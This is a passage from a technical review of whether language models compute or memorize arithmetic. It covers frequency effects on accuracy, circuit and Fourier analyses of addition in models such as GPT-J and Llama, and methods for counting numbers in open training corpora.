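However, 24 differs from 23 in more than frequency. It is even, so its products can end in only five digits, while those of 23 can end in any of ten. A model that guessed the last digit from the operands it recognizes would therefore be right more often with 24. The products of 24 also have more factors. For example, 432 (24 × 18) is the product of six pairs of numbers below 100, including 12 × 36 and 16 × 27, but 414 (23 × 18) is the product of only three, so 432 is likely to appear more often than 414 in training text as the answer to a multiplication. People also write multiples of 24 when they convert days to hours, and have no similar reason to write multiples of 23.

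That last difference is also a difference in frequency, but of multiplications by 24 rather than of the number itself. In the published version, Razeghi and colleagues illustrate the comparison with GPT-J's answer to 23 × 18, which was 462 instead of 414. The answer is roughly the right size but has the wrong last digit, as one might expect from an incomplete set of heuristics. Neither one wrong answer nor one pair of numbers can settle the matter, though. A difference of 20 percentage points is only ten products out of 50, and the researchers chose this pair as an illustration.

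### Searching for memorized sums

OpenAI argued that GPT-3 had not memorized its arithmetic, based on a search reported by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They searched the training data for 2,000 additions and 2,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers from their tests, with the operation written as a symbol or in words. They found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions, less than 1 per cent of each.

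For their other benchmarks, Brown and colleagues removed every test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, along with any shorter question that appeared there in full. In most cases the model's score hardly changed. Razeghi and colleagues consider both checks insufficient because accuracy follows the frequency of single numbers so closely.

Their objection does not show that GPT-3 had memorized the sums. If fewer than 1 per cent of three-digit additions appear in the training data in a recognizable form, a frequency effect on such problems probably has a source other than memorization, such as poorly represented numbers or heuristics that work better for common ones. The search is also weak evidence about the smaller numbers in circuit studies. There are about 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, so any particular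 small sum is likely to appear far more often.

*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports evidence both for and against lookup. A model fine-tuned on 1,920 additions solved 68 per cent of the test problems and did no better on those that overlapped with the training set, which is evidence against lookup, but only from the fine-tuning data. GPT-3 correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with a row of nines, but it gave a row of nines again after the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, which changed the correct answer to 21111110. GPT-3 seems to have associated the nines with the familiar run of digits.

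In the published version of their study, Razeghi and colleagues tried to remove memorized problems. They dropped every combination of two operands and an answer on which the model's average accuracy exceeded 85 per cent, assuming that it had most likely memorized these. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on the frequency of single numbers and of pairs, so they conclude that memorizing whole problems cannot be the only cause. This is reasonable, but high accuracy is a poor sign of memorization, because a model can also achieve it by calculating well on easy problems. Among the remaining problems, common numbers are also still smaller on average than rare ones.

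They also consider whether GPT-J can multiply but fails to recognize rare numbers. They doubt it, because even the rarest of the numbers occur millions of times, and add that a model unable to recognize numbers would lack numerical reasoning anyway. The distinction matters more for someone studying circuits, and a number's high count does not show that the model recognizes it. In newer models, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) traces some arithmetic errors to imprecise embeddings, the lists of values with which a model first represents each token. Adjusting these embeddings to fit the pattern the model had learned for other numbers improved accuracy.

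### A replication during training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the experiment on a family of models that EleutherAI built for this kind of research. The models differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order, and the developers saved copies of each at many points in training. The researchers could therefore count how often each number had appeared in the training text before each copy was saved. They used the preprint's operand ranges and a version of the Pile without duplicate documents.

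The table gives their gaps for multiplication, in percentage points, with four examples in the prompt.

| Model | After 13,000 steps | After 65,000 steps | After 143,000 steps (end of training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 7.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 12.6 | 34.4 | 66.0 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 13.2 | 47.0 | 75.6 |

The final gap in the largest model is close to GPT-J's gap of 70.8 points with four examples. So the result holds for a second family of models, though that family was trained on almost the same text as the first.

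Biderman and colleagues describe the link between frequency and accuracy as an emergent property of larger models, but the small models rarely got a multiplication right, so their accuracy could not have differed much between common and rare numbers. The table shows that the bigger models learned to multiply common numbers long before rare ones. That would happen if they needed to see a number many times to learn how to use it, or if they learned easier problems first. Every model saw the same data, so differences in training text cannot explain why some models have larger gaps in accuracy than others. The replication reuses the earlier problems, so it cannot separate the effects of frequency and operand size.

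The same researchers found a similar pattern in trivia questions. Larger models answered more accurately when the people, places and things in a question and its answer appeared together more often in the training data. Number size is not an obvious confound there, so frequency is a more convincing explanation. But a model can answer a trivia question only if it has stored the fact, whereas it could work out a product it has never seen.

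### Later studies of other tasks

More recent work has examined frequency in newer models and with better controls, but mostly outside arithmetic. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to arithmetic, testing models on questions such as which of two countries has the larger area. Larger countries also tend to appear more often in text, so a model that chose the more common name would often be right. Chan, Huang and colleagues therefore also asked for the smaller country, since choosing the more common name would then usually be wrong.

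They used the OLMo-2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters and public training data. At each stage of training, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from the relative frequency of the two names, their order in the question and their true values. They then measured how much worse the predictions became when they removed each factor. In the earliest available copy of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency mattered most in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. As training continued, order tended to become more important first, and the true values later. On questions about area, only the two largest models learned to compare the true values.

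Chan and colleagues also trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on text in which they had evened out how often each country appeared. The early preference for common names became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. In small models trained on ordinary, uneven frequencies, the preference declined but never quite disappeared. This experiment is better evidence that frequency has an effect of its own than any of the arithmetic studies provide. However, evening out the frequencies required choosing different passages of text, which may also have changed the topics. They have no such experiment for the larger models. The equivalent bias in arithmetic would be a preference for common answers rather than lower accuracy with rare operands.

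Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, looked at words in general. They trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four collections of text, and measured how well the word frequencies in each collection matched those in ten standard tests of knowledge and language. Their measure is the cross-entropy

$$\text{UCE}(Q,P)=-\sum_{w} Q(w)\log P(w)$$

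where *Q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the test and *P*(*w*) its share in the training text. It is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in training. A lower value went with higher accuracy on all ten tests. When the researchers selected training documents to lower it, accuracy on the target tests rose by about 14 percentage points per bit in one collection, while accuracy on other tests showed no such trend. But documents that share a test's vocabulary often share its subject as well, so word frequency may partly stand in for topic. None of the tests was an arithmetic test.

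*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent difference in accuracy between more and less frequent numbers across 13 text-embedding models. These models turn a passage into a list of values so that a computer can compare passages by meaning. Given a question such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", a model should place it closer to an answer containing 220 than to one containing 180. The researchers divided the numbers into a more frequent half and a less frequent half and compared accuracy on the two.

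This result is weak evidence against a frequency effect in arithmetic. The researchers inferred each number's frequency from the length of its embedding instead of counting numbers in training text, because earlier work had found that common tokens tend to have shorter embeddings. The models also compared magnitudes instead of doing arithmetic, and their average accuracy on whole numbers from 1 to 999 was 51.9 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Unless one half scored below 50 per cent, the halves differed by at most about 4 points on average. Accuracy did fall with number length, from 55.9 per cent on one-digit numbers to 50.0 per cent on four-digit ones, but these numbers differ in size and token count as well as frequency.

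### When accuracy is almost perfect

The most relevant question for circuit studies is whether frequency still matters in a model that solves nearly all the problems, which the arithmetic results only partly answer. GPT-J's best score on addition was 91.4 per cent, with four examples, and Razeghi and colleagues still found an accuracy gap of 15.0 points by first operand and 24.8 by pair. Frequency and accuracy can therefore still be linked when a model is about 90 per cent accurate, whatever the cause.

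Above that, there is little evidence. GPT-J converted decades to years with 96.7 per cent accuracy when given four examples. The gap could have been as large as 33 points, but it was between 0 and 2.9, depending on which terms the researchers counted. This result is more informative than the zero gap at 99.6 per cent, but the test contained only 100 conversions, so an average run produced about three errors. If these had fallen at random, there would be roughly a 70 per cent chance that none was among the ten rarest conversions. Converting decades to years is also an unusually easy task.

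None of the more recent studies described here repeats the arithmetic test on a newer model. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not say whether Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 200 errors in 10,000 additions were mostly on rare numbers. When a model makes so few errors, the ratio of error rates is more revealing than the gap in accuracy. For example, if the model made 50 errors on the 1,000 problems with the rarest numbers and 5 on the 1,000 with the most common, the gap would be only 4.5 percentage points, but the model would be ten times as likely to make a mistake with the rare numbers.

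## What circuits found on small numbers have shown

Circuit studies give more direct evidence of how a model adds than accuracy figures do, because researchers change the activations inside the model and measure the effect on the answer. Researchers largely agree on where in the network the answer appears, and that the model computes the answer's rough size and last digit separately. They disagree about whether this amounts to one general method or many partial rules, and the narrow range of numbers studied makes this harder to settle.

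### Where the answer appears

Stolfo and colleagues patched the MLP and attention layers of four models: GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. For each of the four operations, they wrote six phrasings and drew 50 pairs of questions per phrasing, mostly with numbers from 1 to 300. Each prompt began with two solved examples.

In GPT-J, patching had a large effect in three places: the first MLP layer at the operand positions, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position of the prompt, and the MLP layers around layer 20 at that same last position. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the early layers process each number separately, attention carries information about both numbers to the end of the prompt, and the late MLPs produce the answer there.

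To check the last step, they repeated the patching with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still have an effect, because the operands differ. A component that carries only the answer should have none. They measured how much of the total MLP effect came from the second half of the layers at the last position:

$$\text{late share}=\frac{\sum_{m\in\text{late}}\log(1+E_m)}{\sum_{m\in\text{all}}\log(1+E_m)}$$

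Here *E*ₘ is the patching effect of MLP *m*. The late share fell sharply in every model when the answers were the same.

| Model and task | Late share, different answers (%) | Late share, same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, arithmetic in digits | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-J, arithmetic in number words | 27.8 | 4.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, arithmetic | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, arithmetic | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Goat, arithmetic | 33.5 | 7.4 |
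| GPT-J, finding a number in the prompt | 8.7 | not applicable |
| GPT-J, recalling a fact | 4.2 | not applicable |

The results for LLaMA and Goat come from a much smaller set of problems. LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so Stolfo and colleagues kept only problems with single-digit answers. If the operands start at 1, there are 36 such additions, or 20 if order doesn't matter. Sums like 3 + 4 are among those a model is most likely to have memorized, so these results are little evidence of how a model would handle larger numbers.

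In an experiment with three operands, the late layers took on this role during fine-tuning. On questions such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others, fine-tuning raised the late share in Pythia 2.8B from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent and the model's accuracy to about 40 per cent.

### Why the location does not rule out lookup

When GPT-J recalls a fact, such as which country Paris is the capital of, patching has its largest effect in the early MLPs at the position of the subject, "Paris", where earlier research had found that models store facts. Stolfo and colleagues also ranked all 4,096 neurons (single values in the MLP's output) in layer 19 by their effect on each task. The top 400 for arithmetic and the top 400 for facts overlapped by 9 to 10 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was 50 per cent between arithmetic written in digits and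 arithmetic written in words, and 22 to 23 per cent between arithmetic and finding a number in the prompt.

A model that does arithmetic and recalls facts in different places could still be recalling its arithmetic. It can retrieve a fact about Paris at the position of that word, because the fact depends on one subject, but it can't look up a sum until information about both numbers has reached the same position. In these models that happens at the end of the prompt, after the middle attention layers. A table of sums would therefore have to be in the later layers, which is where Stolfo and colleagues found the answer.

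The chance-level overlap between neurons is no better as evidence against lookup. A model could use different neurons for sums and capitals whether it stores the sums or computes them. Layer 19 also contributes little to recalling facts, so the ranking of its neurons for that task may be mostly noise.

Stolfo and colleagues used only numbers from 1 to 20 in their neuron comparison. In that range, there are 190 possible additions, or 100 if order doesn't matter, counting only those whose answers are also 20 or less. These include the sums that children learn by heart. Stolfo and colleagues conclude only that the circuits for arithmetic and for facts are distinct, which the evidence supports.

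### Rough size and remainders

Zhou and colleagues studied what the layers of GPT-2-XL contribute to its answers. They fine-tuned the model on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" and held back a tenth of the problems for testing. The model got 99.74 per cent of these right.

Zhou and colleagues then read off the model's provisional answer at each of its 48 layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations. Between layers 20 and 30, the provisional answer was seldom right but often within 10 of the correct one. They take this as evidence that the model calculates, because they would expect a stored answer to appear all at once at some layer. But a table of stored answers spread over many layers could also produce gradual improvement, since each layer would add only part of the score for the right answer.

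Their main evidence comes from Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Here the pattern is the model's scores, at a given layer, for the possible answers from 0 to 520. A wave with period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers or all odd ones, and a wave with period 10 raises the scores of numbers that share a last digit. A wave with a very long period raises the scores of a whole region of numbers. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves together were enough to single out 108. Across the test set, the prominent short-period waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

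To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They set the boundary between slow and fast waves at the fiftieth component, which has a period of 520/50, or 10.4.

| Waves removed | From attention layers only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (period above 10.4) | 99.1% correct | 35.9% correct | 5.9% correct |
| Fast (period of 10.4 or less) | 78.4% correct | 98.1% correct | 27.1% correct |

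Without the slow waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. So the model uses the slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and the fast ones to pick the exact number. A table of whole sums would not naturally fail in these two separate ways, because each entry would contain the complete answer.

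The accuracy of 99.74 per cent is weaker evidence of calculation than it looks. Zhou and colleagues kept the test problems out of the fine-tuning data, but many of them may have appeared in GPT-2-XL's pretraining data. If 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 count as different problems in the dataset, about 80 per cent of the test problems also appeared in the fine-tuning data with the two numbers swapped.

Another of their experiments largely avoids the problem of pretraining. They trained the 12-layer GPT-2-small on the same additions from random starting values, and it solved only 53.95 per cent of the test problems. When they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed, it solved 100 per cent in all five runs. An embedding describes a single number, so it cannot contain the sums of pairs. The network must have learned a method that works for pairs it had not seen in training,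 though it may have seen some of them in reverse order.

This is the best evidence of generalization in the study. It also suggests that the pretrained embeddings of numbers up to 260, including the rarer ones, were precise enough for exact addition. But it only shows what a small network can learn from some 54,000 worked additions. A language model trained on ordinary text might use its embeddings differently. Zhou and colleagues did find similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 when they prompted the models with four solved examples and no fine-tuning, and those models' errors were mostly multiples of 10.

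### Neurons that follow partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues examined models without fine-tuning, mainly Llama 3 8B, and gave them no solved examples. They used only problems the model solved correctly, with 100 per operation to find a circuit and another 100 to test it. The faithfulness score of 0.96 comes from this test. Probes could recover the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the researchers concentrated on the MLPs in the second half of the model.

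An MLP's output is a weighted sum,

$$\text{MLP output}=\sum_n a_n\mathbf{v}_n$$

where *a*ₙ is the activation of neuron *n* and **v**ₙ is a fixed list of values that the neuron adds to the model's activations. A researcher can therefore determine which problems activate a neuron and which answers it makes more likely. Nikankin and colleagues patched each neuron and ranked them by their average effect. Only 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. Around 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone.

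They then plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with one operand along each side. The plots showed stripes, bands and repeating patterns, whereas a neuron that stored a single sum would have produced an isolated point. For example, on 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond to properties such as an even first operand. The researchers compared the problems that activated each neuron most strongly with those that each type of rule should cover, and counted an overlap above 60 per cent as a match. Of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation, 91 per cent matched at least one rule.

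Switching off all the neurons that followed one rule lowered accuracy most on problems to which that rule applied. The researchers then took each problem and switched off the neurons that most closely followed the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons chosen at random from those that followed other rules.

The second experiment shows that the labels predict which neurons matter for a given problem, but it shows less about how the neurons work together. Neurons whose rules don't apply to a problem are mostly inactive on it, so switching them off should make little difference however the model adds. A model using a general algorithm would also fail after switching off the neurons that respond to the correct answer's last digit and approximate size.

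Selecting neurons by their average effect also makes stored sums hard to detect. A neuron that stored only 7 + 5 would have no effect on nearly all problems, so its average would be close to zero and it would not rank among the top 200. The test problems are unlikely to reveal stored sums either. If the researchers drew operands evenly from 0 to 300, both numbers would be 12 or less in only 169 of 90,601 additions, or about one in 540. A sample of 100 would probably contain none. The high faithfulness score therefore shows that the partial rules are enough for typical pairs in the range, but the model could still have memorized the few hundred sums that people write most often.

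### Why the rules sometimes fail

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it did not. The failed problems had more heuristic neurons on average, but together those neurons contributed slightly less to the score of the right answer. The researchers conclude that the rules failed because they supported the right answer too weakly, not because there were too few of them.

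A model that represented some operands imprecisely would fail in the same way. If its activations for an even number did not clearly mark it as even, a neuron that responds to even operands would respond only weakly. Rare numbers are the most likely to have this problem, so a frequency effect could arise even if the model had all the rules it needed. A researcher could test this by checking whether each neuron misses more of the problems its rule should cover when the operands are rare.

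The researchers traced how the rules developed in Pythia-6.9B, using saved copies from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons emerged gradually. In the intermediate copies, the neurons that survived to the end made up an average of 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem's rules brought accuracy close to zero in every copy. They infer that the heuristics did not replace an earlier mechanism.

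That conclusion covers only the period examined. The checkpoint at step 23,000 was the first to perform well at arithmetic, so the model could have relied on memorized sums before then, as networks that memorize first and generalize later do.

They conclude that the model has memorized rules rather than sums, which puts the mechanism "somewhere in the middle" between an algorithm and memorization. The case against a complete table of sums is good, because so many neurons respond to broad groups of problems. Their argument against an algorithm depends partly on the model's imperfect accuracy, which they contrast with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, but an algorithm also makes mistakes when its inputs are imprecise.

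### Numbers as positions on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret similar evidence as an algorithm. They propose that a model represents each number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line gives the number's size, and each circle gives the number's remainder after division by one of the periods. The circle with period 2, for example, gives whether the number is odd or even. The matrix *C* turns these nine values into activations.

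Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description by replacing GPT-J's activations for an operand with values calculated from the helix formula and measuring how much this raised the score (logit) of the correct answer. The real activations raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the result was not simply due to the formula's flexibility. The helix came even closer to the real activations on subtraction (7.05 compared with 7.45), but fell further short on some other tasks, such as multiplying a number by 1.5 (5.16 compared with 7.86). They accept that the model may use additional structure for such tasks.

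They describe an addition procedure that earlier researchers named the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of the two operands to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum, much as one adds two turns of a dial. MLPs 19 to 27 then convert this helix into scores for the possible answers. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 83.9 per cent of the attention layers' total effect.

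Their main evidence is that the helix of the sum describes the activations at the last position well. But a lookup table could produce the same helix. If the model represents 95 as a point on a helix whenever it represents that number, a component that retrieved 95 from a table would put the same helix at the end of the prompt. The question is how MLPs 14 to 18 get from the operands to the answer. Rotating a circle requires a trigonometric identity,

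$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they could not isolate this computation in the model. They add that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix of the sum had less effect than in the other two models.

The behaviour of individual neurons is better evidence against a memorised table of sums. "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" modelled the input to each of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons, 1 per cent of the total, as a combination of linear and periodic functions of the operands *a* and *b* and their sum. When the modelled inputs replaced the real ones, the neurons kept about 75 per cent of their normal performance. Neurons that each stored a few unrelated sums would not be expected to have inputs that vary so smoothly with the operands.

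### The break at 100

All of Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition problems have operands below 100. When they analysed GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 together, the direction of greatest variation had a sharp break at 100. They infer that the model represents three-digit numbers differently, and fitted their straight line only to the numbers from 0 to 99.

Frequency is unlikely to have caused the break. Under the power law that Cacioli fitted to web text, 100 is less than 1 per cent rarer than 99, and in real text it is probably more common than 99 because it is a round number. The change from two digits to three is a more natural explanation, even though both numbers are single tokens.

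The repeating part of the representation continues beyond 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 across the whole range from 0 to 360. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the same 63 waves were the most prominent in all of them. They also trained probes to read numbers up to 999 from the activations of six models. On numbers the probes had not been trained on, those based on waves were more than 90 per cent accurate in most cases.

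A model might process last digits in much the same way for 347 + 231 as for 47 + 31, but use a different mechanism to estimate the size of the larger sum. Finding a circuit on operands below 100 cannot show whether it does.

Štefánik and colleagues also report that strengthening the wave pattern inside a model can reduce its arithmetic errors, which suggests that some errors come from imprecise representations rather than a missing rule or stored answer. They also found that in Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on bare arithmetic, but probes trained on bare arithmetic worked poorly on sentences. Circuits that researchers have found using only prompts like "226 − 68 =" could likewise generalize poorly to sentences.

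### Tracing 36 + 59

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on tracing the steps a model takes to answer a particular prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, which describes the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement has many components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because each feature tends to respond to something a person can recognize, researchers can draw a graph of which features activate which others.

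*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, including on the problem 36 + 59. The graph has two main paths. In the first, features that respond to the approximate size of the operands lead to an estimate of around 92. In the second, a feature that responds to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 favours answers ending in 5. Together they lead to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate.

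The paper calls features like the second one lookup-table features, but each stores one entry in a table of last digits, not the sum 36 + 59. Among numbers below 100, ten end in 6 and ten end in 9, so this feature can help with 100 of the 10,000 ordered pairs. The model can use the same entry for 96 + 89 as for 6 + 9, so training on common sums also helps with rare ones. If this is how a model finds last digits, its accuracy on them should depend much more on how often pairs of final digits occur than on how often the operands themselves occur.

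The same feature was active in text that contained no explicit sum such as "36 + 59", including spreadsheets and a list of citations in which the model had to predict a year of publication. This is evidence against a store of answers to written arithmetic problems.

In a test on a small model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. For each graph, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the output match exactly, but they note that the mechanism may still differ. They therefore check the graphs by altering features in the original model, and the results generally agree with the graphs, with some deviations.

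Training the replacement may also make a model's arithmetic look more like lookup than it is, because the training penalizes having many features active at once. A smooth wave is active to some degree for almost every pair of numbers, so it incurs a large penalty, while a feature that responds only to numbers ending in 6 and 9 incurs a small one. A model that rotated a circle with ten positions might therefore appear in the graph as a table with a separate entry for each combination of last digits.

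### One sum in each account

The Clock account of 36 + 59 can be worked out by hand. Each number corresponds to a turn on each circle, and the two turns on each circle are added together.

| Period of circle | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Total | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
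| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The linear part of the helix rules out 195. In principle, that part and the circle with period 100 would be enough, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a small error would change the answer. The circles with shorter periods make the answer more reliable. On the circle with period 10, for example, 95 and 96 are 36 degrees apart.

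Zhou and colleagues report that slow waves favour numbers near 95, while fast waves favour odd numbers and numbers ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues describe some neurons that respond when the answer falls in a certain range and others that respond when it has a certain remainder, with 95 receiving the most support overall. Claude combines an estimate from one path with a last digit from another. Stolfo and colleagues report that the late MLPs supply 95 after attention has brought the operands together, but they do not explain how the model finds it.

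None of these accounts requires a stored answer to 36 + 59, and none involves carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, as children learn to do. The estimate of the sum's size already includes the carry. Because the answer must end in 5, the candidates are 10 apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one.

The accounts differ on what attention does. Zhou and colleagues attribute the calculation of remainders mainly to the attention layers, while Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark find that attention mostly moves information and the MLPs do the calculation. The difference may arise because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their model, GPT-2-XL, but the results could also be compatible. In GPT-J, five of the 20 important heads pass on an answer that earlier MLPs produced. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, filtering the attention layers' output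 would remove remainders that the MLPs had calculated.

### Heuristics or Clock

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree about the same kind of network. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their Llama models are closely related. Both found that about 1 per cent of the neurons account for most of the arithmetic performance, and that many of these respond to remainders. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that favours answers with a certain last digit as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as reading a position on a circle.

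Part of the difference comes from their methods. Nikankin and colleagues defined types of rule in advance and looked for neurons that matched them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each neuron with a formula that has 27 adjustable values, which is flexible enough to approximate many of those rules, particularly when no operand exceeds 99. Each team could therefore describe most of the other's neurons using its own method.

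The two accounts differ in how consistently the model's method should work across problems. The Clock adds numbers as turns on a dial, which works the same way for every pair, so it should be about as reliable for 83 + 14 as for 80 + 10 if the model represents all four numbers equally well. A bag of heuristics could be less consistent, because the model learns each rule separately and may leave gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that don't respond to some problems their rules should cover. They also argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula reproduces only three quarters of the model's performance, so other rules could also be involved.

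Goodfire's 2026 work on Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to showing whether the model reuses one component for addition or learned separate rules for each kind of question. The researchers could separate the addition component's neurons by the circle they use, and individual neurons had strikingly similar activation patterns across four tasks, including sums and questions about dates. This favours a reusable component but doesn't settle whether it covers every number equally well. The researchers also needed unnaturally large alterations to change the model's answers.

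Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all do worse when the operands are large, which neither account explains by itself. If the models add by turning around a clock, adding 90 should be no harder than adding 10. The models may represent larger numbers less precisely because those numbers are rarer, or they may have weaker rules for them. They may also have trouble with three-digit answers. Of the 10,000 problems, 4,950 have an answer of 100 or more, and these have larger operands on average.

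## Counting numbers in training text and choosing operands

To test whether frequency itself affects a model's arithmetic, a researcher needs problems whose operands differ in frequency but are alike in every other way that affects difficulty. The researcher first picks a model with public training text, then counts how often each number appears in that text, and finally chooses operands that meet these conditions.

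### Models with public training text

Most downloadable models are released without their training text. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases. None of the 27 that offer little beyond the trained parameters met the audit's standard for replicable training data, while all 14 of the more open releases did, including the OLMo, Marin and K2 families. Meta's report on Llama 1 named its data sources and the share of each, but its later report on Llama 3.1 has no equivalent breakdown.

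GPT-J and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, so number counts from it apply to them directly. Pythia's developers also released the text in training order, as *Puro-2B* (2026) notes. However, both models are weak at arithmetic, even with operands below 100.

Olmo 3 is a newer option, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every intermediate copy of the model and the text for each stage of training. They distinguish the data pool (the cleaned source text) from the data mix (the text the model trained on, which may repeat parts of the pool). Counts should come from the mix. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similarly open release from September 2026, a model with 16 billion parameters that uses 2.8 billion of them for each token.

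For recent models, researchers need to count numbers in more than the main pretraining text. Developers often follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on specialised text that may include a lot of computer-generated mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists four sources of such mathematics for OLMo 2, totalling 10.6 billion tokens. That is about 0.2 per cent of the size of the pretraining mix, but these sources probably contain far more worked calculations per page than ordinary web text. One of them has 725,000 documents that average 40 tokens each. If one in ten contained a sum of two numbers below 100, there would be an average of about 14 examples for each of the 5,050 possible pairs, and a count of the pretraining mix alone would miss them all.

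### Search tools and their traps

*Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search index that can count any string in a trillion-token collection in under 20 milliseconds on average. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the public version covers the Pile, C4 (a large collection of web pages), Dolma and the OLMo 2 training text, but not the Olmo 3 training text. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the index for the finished model is a better choice than the one for the pretraining mix because it contains 35 billion more tokens, presumably from later stages of training.

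Most of these indexes use Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits numbers into digits. A search for 24 can therefore also match the start of 240 or 2400. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) avoids this by searching for each number with a space on both sides, but this misses 24 when a comma or full stop follows it.

Pair counts have a different problem, which is sampling error. When a search term has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the total from a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. Every number below 100 is far above that limit. Suppose 24 appears in 5 million documents and appears near 68 in 100 of them. The sample covers 1 per cent of the documents, so it will contain one of the 100 on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't show that a pair is absent. Raising the limit to its maximum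 of 500,000 makes a false zero very unlikely in this example. The default window also needs to be narrower, because it allows 100 tokens between the two numbers, whereas Razeghi and colleagues counted pairs within five words.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a more compact index that searches characters instead of tokens. It covers the Pile and several 2025 crawls of the web. A search for 24 now also finds 2024 and 1245, but a researcher can subtract these matches. If *C* is the number of times a string of characters occurs, and *d* and *e* stand for any digit, then the number of times 24 occurs with no digit on either side is

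$$N(24)=C(24)-\sum_d C(d24)-\sum_d C(24d)+\sum_{d,e} C(d24e)$$

The last term corrects for strings such as 1245, which the two middle terms both subtract. Covering every number up to 999 requires counts for all strings of one to five digits, or 111,110 searches. Xu and colleagues report that short searches take up to 0.4 seconds, so all of them would take up to about 12 hours. The method still counts the 24 in 24,000 and 3.24. The public service has no search for pairs, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*.

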